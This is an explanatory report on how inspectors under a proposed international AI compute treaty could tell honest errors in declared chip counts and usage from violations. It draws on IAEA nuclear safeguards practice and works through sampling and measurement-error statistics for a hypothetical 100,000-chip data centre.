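# Discrepancies between declared and observed AI compute: telling honest error from violation

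## What an AI compute declaration states and how it can be checked

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by limiting this computing power, or "compute". Each party to such an agreement would file a declaration stating which chips it holds, where they are, how powerful they are and what its developers use them for. Inspectors would then visit the sites, take their own readings and compare them with the declaration.

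Declared and observed figures will almost never match exactly. Chips break, clerks mistype serial numbers, meters drift, and a state that intends to cheat will try to make its missing chips look like the result of ordinary faults or mistakes. A discrepancy is any such inconsistency within a party's own records, between its records and its reports, or between either of these and what inspectors observe. An agreement needs a way to decide which discrepancies to ignore, which to ask about and which to treat as violations. No treaty limiting AI compute exists as of December 2026, so nobody has yet had to decide this for chips. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, financial auditors and export-control officials have faced the same problem for decades, but applying their methods to AI rests on proposals and inference.

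### Why agreements would count compute

Ideally, negotiators would limit dangerous capability directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. The number of arithmetic operations used in training is a rough proxy that a developer can estimate in advance.

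Compute is also physical, unlike the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board pointed out in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas a government can find, count and withhold chips. A single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. A commentary in War on the Rocks in August 2026 called monitoring training compute the most straightforward of the available verifiable limits. It recalled that the 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground tests because checking them, unlike other tests, would have required intrusive inspection.

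There are good objections to the proxy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit allows more capable models each year. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume for planning purposes that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would need to watch small data centres too. Even a perfectly verified operation count may not track the danger. These objections are mostly about where a limit should sit, but their practical consequence for inspectors is that smaller and smaller quantities of chips come to matter.

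### Chips held, capacity and use

A declaration would state three quantities, and any one of them can be right while another is wrong.

The simplest quantity to declare is the number of chips held. Under the MIRI draft, each party would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to submit a register of every chip cluster above a size threshold, giving the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The threshold is low, equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose it to exclude hobbyists. They concede that although intelligence services can probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

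A bare count treats a weak chip and a strong one alike, so the second quantity is capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. In the unit that US export controls use, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles, that is a score of 15,840. A site's capacity is then the sum over its chip types, with *n* the number of chips of each type:

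$$\text{capacity} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{\text{TPP}_i}{15{,}840}$$

A thousand chips with a score of 31,680 each count as 2,000 H100-equivalents. If an operator replaced a thousand H100s with them, the chip count would stay the same but the capacity would double.

The third quantity, use, describes what the chips did, which the first two figures do not show. It is a total of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour) or of operations, broken down by purpose, such as training new models or serving customers. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would need 7.3 days (about 2,800 GPU-hours) to reach the lower limit and two years (about 280,000 GPU-hours) to reach the higher.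 A site with 100,000 H100s at the same efficiency would use 280,000 GPU-hours in under three hours, so a party could declare every chip correctly and still carry out a banned run.

Getting all three figures into one declaration is difficult because different companies often hold them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. A government compiling its declaration would have to match the owner's hardware inventory with the renter's job records, and this would probably introduce some discrepancies before any inspection began.

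### How inspectors could observe each quantity

Proposals rely on four main methods of observation. In a serial-number check, an inspector reads the number on each device and checks it against the register. In a site inspection, a team counts the chips, looks for signs of tampering and installs cameras so that no one can remove declared chips unseen. Power metering records the electricity the chips draw. Analysts use this to estimate how much computing took place, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on much besides the meter. Workload logs are the operator's own record of each job's chips, hours and purpose. Inspectors can test them by rerunning a sample of the jobs on hardware that both sides trust.

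The first two bear on the number of chips. Once inspectors have confirmed which models of chip are in the racks, they can calculate capacity from that number. A site's power supply provides a rough outside check because it limits how many chips the site can run. Checking use depends on the logs and the meters, which provide weaker evidence. The UN board cautioned that a tamper-detecting power meter can verify how much energy a chip used over time but not what it was computing.

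Meters and logs are more useful together than separately. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe a system in which inspectors confirm that declared jobs are genuine and then check that the jobs' compute adds up to the total implied by sensors in the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this approach "compute accounting". Inspectors multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period to get the available chip-hours, then subtract the chip-hours they have verified. The operator has to show that the remainder is too small for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call that last step "non-trivial", and they doubt that inspectors could classify jobs from power readings alone when a state is trying to deceive them.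 Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn how much power a known job draws over time.

All of this concerns sites that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem and rely largely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies to detect them. The two problems overlap when a chip goes missing from a declared site, because it may be running in an undeclared one. That is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work gives two more: many data centres train no AI, and the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch.

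Some of these methods are much closer to ready than others. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once if governments let them in. Harack and colleagues rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round both sensors and built-in chip security until much more research is done. The UN board found no consensus on security features inside the chips, with expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In the early years of an agreement, the chip count would therefore probably be much more reliable than the figure for use, and an inspectorate (the technical body that checks declarations) would have to interpret a discrepancy in one differently from a discrepancy in the other.

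### Proposals and precedents as of December 2026

Most of the detailed schemes come from researchers. In November 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that AI developers log their compute by purpose and have outside auditors check the result. A week after the second of these, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addressed the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars, which is rare in this literature. They examine how to turn a broad aim into a concrete claim that someone could check, and they sort the ways of checking into three groups, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They offer the paper as support for dialogue and say that the mechanisms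 vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

Governments have moved toward AI oversight, but none of the following steps obliges anyone to declare chips. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI (Amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of such systems and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same month, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In late November, their presidents agreed that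 humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The working examples of declaration and inspection come from two older organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Its inspectors verify what states declare, while a Board of Governors drawn from the member states decides whether a state has failed to comply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires each party to declare its stocks and production plants for inspection and destruction. It also separates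 the technical staff who inspect from the political bodies that judge compliance, an Executive Council and a conference of all the parties.

The MIRI draft copies this separation. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checking, and an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would hold the political power. Because the Council can act only by consensus, a formal decision against either country would apparently need that country's consent. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by having both countries run their own verification in parallel, so neither depends on the shared body to learn what the other is doing.

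### A site that declares 100,000 chips

In a hypothetical case, a party declares a data centre with 100,000 chips. Each chip is a single device rated at exactly one H100-equivalent, so the site's chip count equals its capacity in H100-equivalents. Inspectors scan every device in the building and find 99,400, which is 600 (0.6%) fewer than declared.

The inspectors also compare a month of power readings with the site's workload log. The metered energy implies 4% more GPU-hours than the site logged. A site of this size has at most 72 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If it logged 50 million, the estimate from the meters would be 52 million, which leaves 2 million GPU-hours missing from the log.

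So there are fewer chips than the party declared, and they seem to have done more work. Each gap is open to four readings:

- **Measurement error.** The scanner missed some devices, or the analysts' conversion from energy to GPU-hours is slightly off, and nothing at the site is amiss.
- **A bookkeeping mistake.** Someone entered a delivery of chips twice, or the logging software dropped some jobs.
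- **A permitted but unreported change.** The operator sent 600 chips to another declared site, or ran extra jobs of a kind the agreement allows, and told nobody.
- **Concealment.** The chips are in a building that the party never declared, or the operator kept a prohibited training run out of the log.

The scan and the meter readings fit all four explanations. Moving 600 chips to another declared site leaves the same gap in the register as moving them to a secret one. The two gaps may also have different causes. For example, a clerk's error could explain the chip count while a hidden training run explains the energy use, or the other way round.

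## Discrepancy, anomaly and noncompliance in nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors face the same ambiguity with uranium and plutonium. A missing container may result from a typing error or a weapons programme, and the evidence can look much the same at first. The agency therefore calls a difference not yet explained a discrepancy, a condition that might point to cheating an anomaly, and a violation noncompliance.

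Each state that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors look for signs of diversion, which means taking material out of peaceful use for weapons or for unknown purposes. These agreements follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Some states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

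### The IAEA's terms

The IAEA's broadest term is "safeguards implementation issue", which the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as anything the agency comes across in its work that needs clarification or follow-up.

"Discrepancy" is a narrower term. It means an inconsistency within a plant operator's records, or between those records, the state's reports and what inspectors find. Inspectors resolve a discrepancy by attributing it to an innocent cause or accepting another satisfactory explanation. If they can do neither, they may determine that declared material is "unaccountably missing".

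An anomaly is an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or any other issue that keeps the IAEA from drawing a conclusion about the state. Inspectors may have found a possible sign of cheating, such as a tampered camera, or they may have found nothing suspicious but been unable to finish their work. The agency's list of possible anomalies includes failure to attain a safeguards objective for any reason, so calling something an anomaly is not an accusation.

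The Glossary defines noncompliance as "a violation by a State of its obligations under its safeguards agreement", with no minimum level of seriousness. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that only a material breach should qualify, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. The Board of Governors must report noncompliance to the UN Security Council, which he argues makes sense only for serious matters. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, uses a lower threshold in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. He counts undeclared material, obstruction of inspectors and starting to build a nuclear plant without telling the agency as clear cases. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, writes that member states have not tried to agree on a definition. The Glossary cannot settle the question because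 it has no legal status.

The agency's 2001 edition described diversion as the undeclared removal of *declared* material from a facility. Carlson objected that a state could then escape the prohibition by never declaring the material. The 2022 edition refers instead to material "required to be safeguarded", whether or not the state declared it. An agreement on AI chips would need similar wording to cover chips that were never registered.

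### How a discrepancy becomes more serious

The IAEA can classify a discrepancy as a possible anomaly on size alone, if inspectors draw up the material balance for a plant and find a significant difference in its inventory. What counts as significant depends partly on how precisely the plant can measure its material. The IAEA also treats a question as a possible anomaly if it remains unresolved after follow-up.

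A state's conduct can be a possible anomaly even if all its nuclear material is accounted for. Examples are denying or restricting access that the agency has a right to, tampering with the agency's equipment, making significant changes to a plant without reporting them, and ignoring agreed measurement standards. Staff then assess how far each issue affects their ability to draw a conclusion about the state. They do not have to decide at this stage whether anyone meant to cheat.

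The reasoning behind this rests on a hypothesis that Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, consider common to all IAEA safeguards. Noncompliance should leave physical or documentary traces that inspectors can detect, so if they detect none, they may conclude that the state is complying. The better the search, the more credible that conclusion is. If the state refuses a visit, the conclusion is weaker because inspectors can't search a place where they might have found a trace.

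### Letters, visits and special inspections

The IAEA first asks the state for clarification and takes its concerns to the Board if that fails, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. Under the standard agreement, a state may correct its accounting reports later and must clarify any report when the IAEA asks. It must also send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost material beyond an agreed limit.

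The IAEA must in turn tell the state what it has found. Its statements take their names from paragraph 90 of the standard agreement and Article 10 of the Additional Protocol.

| Statement | What the IAEA tells the state | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 90(a) | What inspectors did at a facility and what they found, including discrepancies and whether these have been resolved | Usually 60 days after the inspection |
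| 90(b) | Its conclusions for each accounting area, including material unaccounted for (the book inventory minus the physical inventory) | Usually 60 days after the end of the month in which it verified the inventory |
| 10.a | What it did under the Additional Protocol, including about questions or inconsistencies | 60 days after the activity |
| 10.b | The results of its work on those questions or inconsistencies | 30 days after it establishes the results |
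| 10.c | The conclusions it has drawn from its work under the Protocol | Every year |

The 90(a) statement is preliminary because staff may still be analysing samples and records when they send it. But it gives the state written notice of a discrepancy while there is time to look for the cause.

The agency also checks shipments against receipts. Every quarter it sends each state concerned a list of international transfers for which it has only the shipper's or only the receiver's report, and twice a year it sends a broader statement that includes transfers within the country. It leaves out amounts below about 0.002 of a "significant quantity" (a significant quantity is roughly enough material for one bomb). A similar routine for chips would catch many cases in which an operator has moved hardware between declared sites but reported only the shipment or only the receipt.

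If letters do not settle a matter, inspectors may need to visit a place, which the Additional Protocol allows through complementary access. They can use this access to resolve an inconsistency or a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete, but not to check every declaration mechanically. They must give written reasons and at least 24 hours' notice. For a place on a site they are already inspecting, the notice can be two hours or, exceptionally, less. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

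The state can also ask for managed access, which lets it protect commercial secrets and other sensitive information as long as inspectors can still resolve the question. Data-centre operators would almost certainly want the same arrangement to protect their customers' code and models.

The IAEA can seek a special inspection to verify a special report, or when it considers the information from the state, including its explanations, inadequate. The agency and the state must consult at once, and access to any additional place, such as an undeclared building, requires the state's agreement. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitrators. When the matter is urgent, the Board can demand action under paragraph 18 of the agreement without waiting for the dispute to end.

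Goldschmidt thought the Board should have used these powers against Syria in November 2008. Syria had denied inspectors access to places and documents. After an earlier request for access, it had also cleared and levelled ground and removed large containers. He proposed that the Board give Syria 30 days to provide access and then have the Director General, who heads the agency's staff, request a special inspection. The Board did not find Syria in noncompliance until 2011.

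### What the Board can do

The Board has 35 members and generally meets five times a year, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). Its power to act on a violation comes from Article XII.C of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, which sets out a simple sequence:

1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
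3. The Board decides whether noncompliance has occurred.
4. If it has, the Board calls on the state to remedy it at once.
5. The Board reports it to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

If the state does not correct its noncompliance within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment and materials. The agency may also suspend the state's rights as a member. These penalties are modest, and real enforcement is up to the Security Council.

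Findlay (2015) reviewed the record in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* and found that no case up to 2015 had followed this path directly. Directors General have tried to settle matters with the state before going to the Board. The Board has often asked for more inspections when it could have made a decision. The Board reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action against either. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting to the Council, and in Iran's case the Board waited from September 2005 to February 2006 to do so.

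The agency can also withhold a favourable assessment, a milder step that does not require a vote. For states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which it reviews every year. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) disclosed that the Secretariat (the agency's staff) could not repeat the conclusion for one state that had previously received it. This was not a finding that the state had violated anything. A compute inspectorate could similarly withhold its annual confirmation of a party's declaration.

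### Acting without proof of diversion

To prove diversion, inspectors would need evidence that material had gone to a prohibited use, and a state that diverts material will do its best to hide that evidence. Carlson cites a negotiating record showing that the committee that drafted the standard agreement foresaw this. The committee therefore wrote paragraph 19, which allows the Board to act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board then has the same powers to report and penalise as under Article XII.C.

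Under paragraph 19, the Board can act if inspectors are unable to rule out diversion, even if they have not shown where the material went. An older IAEA booklet explains that the Board would first satisfy itself that there was "a case to answer", and would treat an inability to verify in the same way as suspected noncompliance. In 1993 the Board relied on both grounds against North Korea. The full title of the IAEA's subsequent *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists the country's noncompliance and the agency's inability to verify non-diversion separately.

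Paragraph 19 gives the state some protection. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided, and it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. According to Carlson, the drafters wanted to protect states from trivial complaints, but they also meant a state's failure to use that opportunity to count against it. Under the agreement, the state cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration.

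Experts disagree about how much choice the Board has in reporting noncompliance. The Board "may" report under paragraph 19 but "shall" report under the Statute. Findlay reads the agreements as giving the agency flexibility over what counts as noncompliance and whether to report it. Carlson thinks that "may" only confirms the Board's power to act on strong suspicion, and that the Board must report once it has made a finding. The negotiating record supports Carlson, but the Board has behaved more as Findlay describes.

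It is harder to decide how much doubt should be enough. The IAEA accepts that it can never provide absolute assurance, so the mere possibility of diversion cannot be the test. Carlson would apply the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. The Board could not infer diversion just because a purpose is unknown; it would need enough evidence to conclude that diversion was more likely than not. This test comes fairly close to requiring proof of diversion, though to a lower standard. In his view, however, a state that prevents the agency from doing its work commits a material breach by that act alone, so the Board does not need to decide whether any material is missing.

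This distinction would matter a great deal for AI because inspectors using present methods could probably not rule out a prohibited training run at any large data centre. A power meter, for example, cannot show what a chip computed. If negotiators copied paragraph 19 word for word, nearly every party with large data centres could face a finding from the first day. A better clause would cover only doubts that a party has caused, for example by refusing access or failing to keep promised records.

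### Who should decide

The Statute does not clearly separate the technical judgement from the political one. It makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", but the Board acts only on noncompliance that it "finds to have occurred". In practice the Secretariat has left that finding to the Board. In 2003 the United States wanted the Director General to use the word "non-compliance" in a report on Iran, hoping this would send the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain preferred to avoid a finding while they negotiated. The agency's lawyers told the Director General that he could choose whether to use the word, and he wrote of "breaches" of Iran's "obligation to comply". Findlay observed in 2016 that the Secretariat had not used the word in any later case.

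Findlay approves of the change. The inspectorate depends on its reputation for neutral, technical work, so he thinks the governments on the Board should take responsibility for declaring a state in noncompliance. He also doubts that a stricter definition would help, because people would still argue over how to apply it to cases that are suspicious but not damning. Involving governments also has a practical benefit, since a finding achieves little unless they are prepared to enforce it, and they are more likely to support a decision they made themselves.

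Goldschmidt mainly objects that the Board was inconsistent. It made formal findings against Libya and Iran but not against South Korea and Egypt, although he thinks all four were in noncompliance. The cautious wording also let Iran argue that its referral to the Security Council had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any noncompliance. Goldschmidt calls this wrong, but the argument would have been harder to make if the Secretariat had used the word "noncompliance". Findlay himself reports that support for findings in Board votes has declined, which he attributes partly to a split between Western and non-aligned states and partly to more complex cases with ambiguous data.

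Goldschmidt proposed that any special report about a particular state should count as a report of noncompliance unless the Secretariat said otherwise in writing. One objection is that staff might then avoid special reports and mention serious breaches only briefly in the annual report. He considered this unlikely, because the agency's credibility would suffer badly if a breach it had played down turned out to be part of a secret programme. The Board could still make no finding, or send a case to the Security Council for information only.

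His rule seems worth copying. It leaves the decision with governments but prevents them from pretending that inspectors found nothing wrong. It would be especially useful under MIRI's draft AI treaty, where the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The inspectorate's report might then be the only official statement that a breach had occurred.

### The missing 600 chips

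The gap of 600 chips at the hypothetical data centre is a discrepancy under the IAEA's definitions as soon as the scan is complete, and it would probably be a possible anomaly as well. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 600 H100s could carry out a banned training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in just under three weeks, so the IAEA's usual 60 days for reporting inspection results would be too slow.

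The 4% gap between the power readings and the workload log is also a discrepancy. If inspectors cannot tell whether the log or their own conversion from energy to GPU-hours is wrong, the gap could become an anomaly even though the party has answered every question. Inspectors would have good reason to improve their measurements, but not yet to accuse anyone.

The outcome of the 600-chip case depends on the party's answer. If the operator shows that it entered one delivery twice, the party corrects its register and inspectors close the case. If the chips are at another declared site, inspectors can confirm this from the serial numbers, but the party would still have broken the MIRI draft's rule requiring notice before a move. That would be noncompliance by the Glossary's definition, though probably not by Carlson's.

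The party might instead claim that the chips had failed and were in a warehouse, but refuse to let inspectors in. If the agreement gave inspectors a right of access to it, the refusal would be an anomaly even if all 600 chips were inside. Inspectors could offer managed access, then request a special inspection, then report the refusal to the political body. Under a clause like paragraph 19, that body could find the party in noncompliance without learning where the chips were.

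## How much difference honest measurement produces

At the hypothetical data centre, inspectors found 600 fewer chips than the party declared, and their power readings implied 4% more computing than the site had logged. To judge either gap, they need to know how far apart two honest figures would normally be. There would be almost no difference between honest chip counts, but honest figures for computing use would probably differ by several percent. At a site this size, a gap of several percent could hide more than a dozen banned training runs a month.

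### Items and bulk material

Some nuclear plants hold their material as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, which an inspector can count and identify by number. Others handle it in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, and have to weigh and sample it. The same equation covers both. Accountants take the physical inventory at the start of a period (PB), add what came in (X), subtract what went out (Y) and compare the result with the physical inventory at the end (PE):

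$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

The part in brackets is the book inventory. A positive MUF (material unaccounted for) means that material appears to be missing, and a negative one means there appears to be a gain.

At plants that hold nuclear material as separate items, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero. Any other result indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, and inspectors should investigate it. At plants that handle bulk material, the agency expects a nonzero MUF, because no measurement is exact and processing leaves some material where it is hard to weigh.

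AI chips are items that can be counted individually. Suppose the site began the year with 98,000 chips, received 3,000 and shipped 1,000. Its book inventory is 100,000, but the scan found 99,400, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 600 chips. The scanner may have missed some of them, but every chip has a serial number, so inspectors know which 600 to look for and can correct scanning errors on the spot. An agreement could therefore set the tolerance for chip counts (the largest discrepancy that triggers no inquiry) at or near zero, as long as it gave operators a few days to look for the missing chips.

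Computing use is more like bulk material, because inspectors estimate it from energy readings. A plant can weigh its plutonium again if a result looks odd, but inspectors cannot remeasure past computing, so they have only the readings they took at the time. The chip-hour is at least a convenient unit. Baker and colleagues point out that cloud companies already bill by it and that a running chip leaves several physical traces, so there may be many workable ways to count the hours.

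### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to scan 100,000 devices to discover that several hundred are missing. They can check a random sample. If they check *n* chips out of *N*, each missing chip has a probability of about 1 − *n/N* of staying out of the sample. The probability that all *D* missing chips stay out is that figure multiplied by itself *D* times. Setting it equal to β, the risk of a miss that the inspectors will accept, and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's basic formula for sample size:

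$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

If 500 of 100,000 chips are missing and a 10% risk of failing to detect this is acceptable, the sample size *n* is 460, which is under half a percent of the chips in the building.

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Random checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 460 |
| 100 | 2,277 |
| 16 | 13,404 |
| 1 | 90,000 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips missing. If 5,000 chips were missing from a million, they would again need only about 460 checks. Small losses take many checks to find. The MIRI draft would start requiring registration at 16 H100s, and inspectors who wanted to find a loss that small would do better to scan every chip.

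Inspectors can also accept a lower probability of detection on each visit. The IAEA commonly plans for 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how much assurance it needs. At 50%, the 500-chip case takes 139 checks. Four such visits, each with a fresh sample, would leave a party about a 6% chance of escaping detection, provided the chips were missing at every visit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states might check each other's AI computing, makes the general point that a party must hide successfully every time because inspectors need to catch only one instance.

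The formula assumes that inspectors choose the sample themselves, after the operator has committed to its register. It also assumes that each check is reliable, since the IAEA counts a detection only if inspectors both select a defective item and recognise it as defective. If a quick look exposed a dummy chip only half the time, they would need about 920 checks, twice as many. Inspectors who find one missing chip also do not know from that how many others are gone. The IAEA draws up a further sampling plan when it finds a defect in the original sample, and chip inspectors would need to do the same.

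### When a gap is statistically significant

For bulk material, accountants first calculate how large MUF is likely to be if nothing has gone. Each term in the equation has its own standard deviation, written σ, which measures the typical size of its error. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

$$\sigma_{MUF} = \sqrt{\sigma_{PB}^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_{PE}^2}$$

If measurement errors are roughly normally distributed, about two-thirds of honest differences fall within one standard deviation (σ) of zero and about 95% within two. The IAEA publishes the relative measurement uncertainty it expects at each type of nuclear plant. These figures date from the 1970s, and the IAEA considers them achievable in normal operation.

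| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty of the material balance |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

Inspectors who test a result against σ can make two errors. They can conclude that material is missing when it is not (a false alarm, or Type I error), or that nothing is missing when something is (a missed detection, or Type II error). The IAEA fixes the false alarm probability before it runs the test, generally at a small value such as 1%. At 1%, a test that looks only for losses raises an alarm when MUF exceeds 2.33σ.

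Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real losses through. To reduce both, inspectors need better measurements or more of them. If an AI agreement covered 500 sites and tested each one monthly, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 60 false alarms a year even if every party complied. *A system overview* argues that an agreement that treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating would soon collapse. It also recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like. A trial period seems well suited to this.

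Statistical significance shows only that measurement error is an unlikely explanation for a discrepancy. The discrepancy may still have an innocent cause or be too small to matter. Auditors judge its size against separate thresholds.

### The 4% gap in computing use

The site logged 50 million GPU-hours in the month, and the meters implied 52 million. Suppose the estimate from the meters has a standard error of 3% and the logs have one of 1%. These are illustrative values, and the meter figure may be generous. The combined error is

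$$\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.2\%$$

or about 1.6 million GPU-hours. The gap of 4% is 1.26 times that. Honest measurement would produce an excess at least this large in about one month out of ten, so on its own it is no reason to suspect anyone.

A 4% gap that appeared every month for a year would be much harder to attribute to chance. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of a twelve-month average is 3.2% divided by the square root of 12, or about 0.9%. An average gap of 4% is more than four standard errors from zero, and the probability of that happening by chance is below one in 100,000.

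But this only works if the errors are independent from month to month. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which averages out as inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic error, which doesn't. If the meter, or the analysts' conversion from energy to GPU-hours, is always 4% too high, twelve identical gaps show only that the bias is stable.

A partial bias can hinder detection nearly as much. Suppose the 3% error in the meter estimate has a systematic component of 2% and the rest is random. The error for a single month is still 3.2%, but the error for a whole year falls only to 2.1%, and adding more months can never bring it below 2%. A steady gap of 4% would therefore stay under the 2.33σ threshold however long the inspectors waited.

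Inspectors would need to estimate the bias directly. The IAEA estimates systematic error by measuring standards, objects whose true value it already knows, and may then adjust its results, though some unknown bias always remains. At a data centre, inspectors could run a job of known size and compare that size with the meter readings. They would have to repeat this whenever the hardware or the cooling changed.

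A test with a 1% false alarm probability would flag a monthly gap above about 7.4%. That is 3.7 million GPU-hours at the site's logged level of use, or 5.3 million if every chip ran for the whole month. The larger figure would cover almost 19 banned training runs of about 280,000 GPU-hours each. If an operator hid one such run among 50 million logged hours, the gap would grow by about 0.6 percentage points, and the monthly test would detect it less than 2% of the time.

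### Plutonium at a large plant

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with scale. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for manufacturing losses.

A hypothetical reprocessing plant recovers 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel. At the expected uncertainty of 1%, σ is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. A test with a 1% false alarm probability would not raise an alarm until 186 kg appeared to be missing. If someone took 8 kg, the annual balance would have about a 1.3% chance of revealing it, barely more than the chance of a false alarm. The test would have a 90% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss only if the plant handled no more than about 220 kg a year.

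By comparison, the IAEA's cut-off for unmatched transfers comes to only 16 grams of plutonium. The agency can be this strict because it compares two reports of what should be the same transfer. The cut-off does not apply to material unaccounted for (MUF), and it does not permit anyone to lose 16 grams.

One remedy is to draw up the balance more often. Under what the IAEA calls near real time accountancy, the operator continually updates detailed records so that inspectors can do this more than once a year. If the 1% uncertainty held for each month at the hypothetical plant, σ would be under 7 kg, and the probability of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kg would be about 13% instead of 1.3%. A slow loss spread across the year would still be hard to detect. Monthly testing also creates twelve chances of a false alarm, so inspectors might want a stricter threshold for each test. The IAEA supplements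 these calculations with seals and cameras.

Shorter periods would help more with computing. The 280,000 GPU-hours of a banned run would be about 17% of an average day's logged use. If the standard error for a single day were also 3.2%, the run would be more than five times that error. To hide it, the operator would have to spread the run over weeks, which would at least delay it.

Some large gaps have a physical cause that takes years to clear up. At a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel, plutonium dust gradually settled inside the equipment. By 1994 about 70 kg had accumulated, nearly nine significant quantities. Nobody showed that any of it had been diverted, but instruments could not measure the dust in place precisely enough to rule out diversion. The operator had to take equipment apart and recover most of the material before the gap became small. Even when an operator's explanation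 is true, inspectors may be unable to confirm the quantity unless the operator does physical work as well as answering questions.

### How accurate power accounting is

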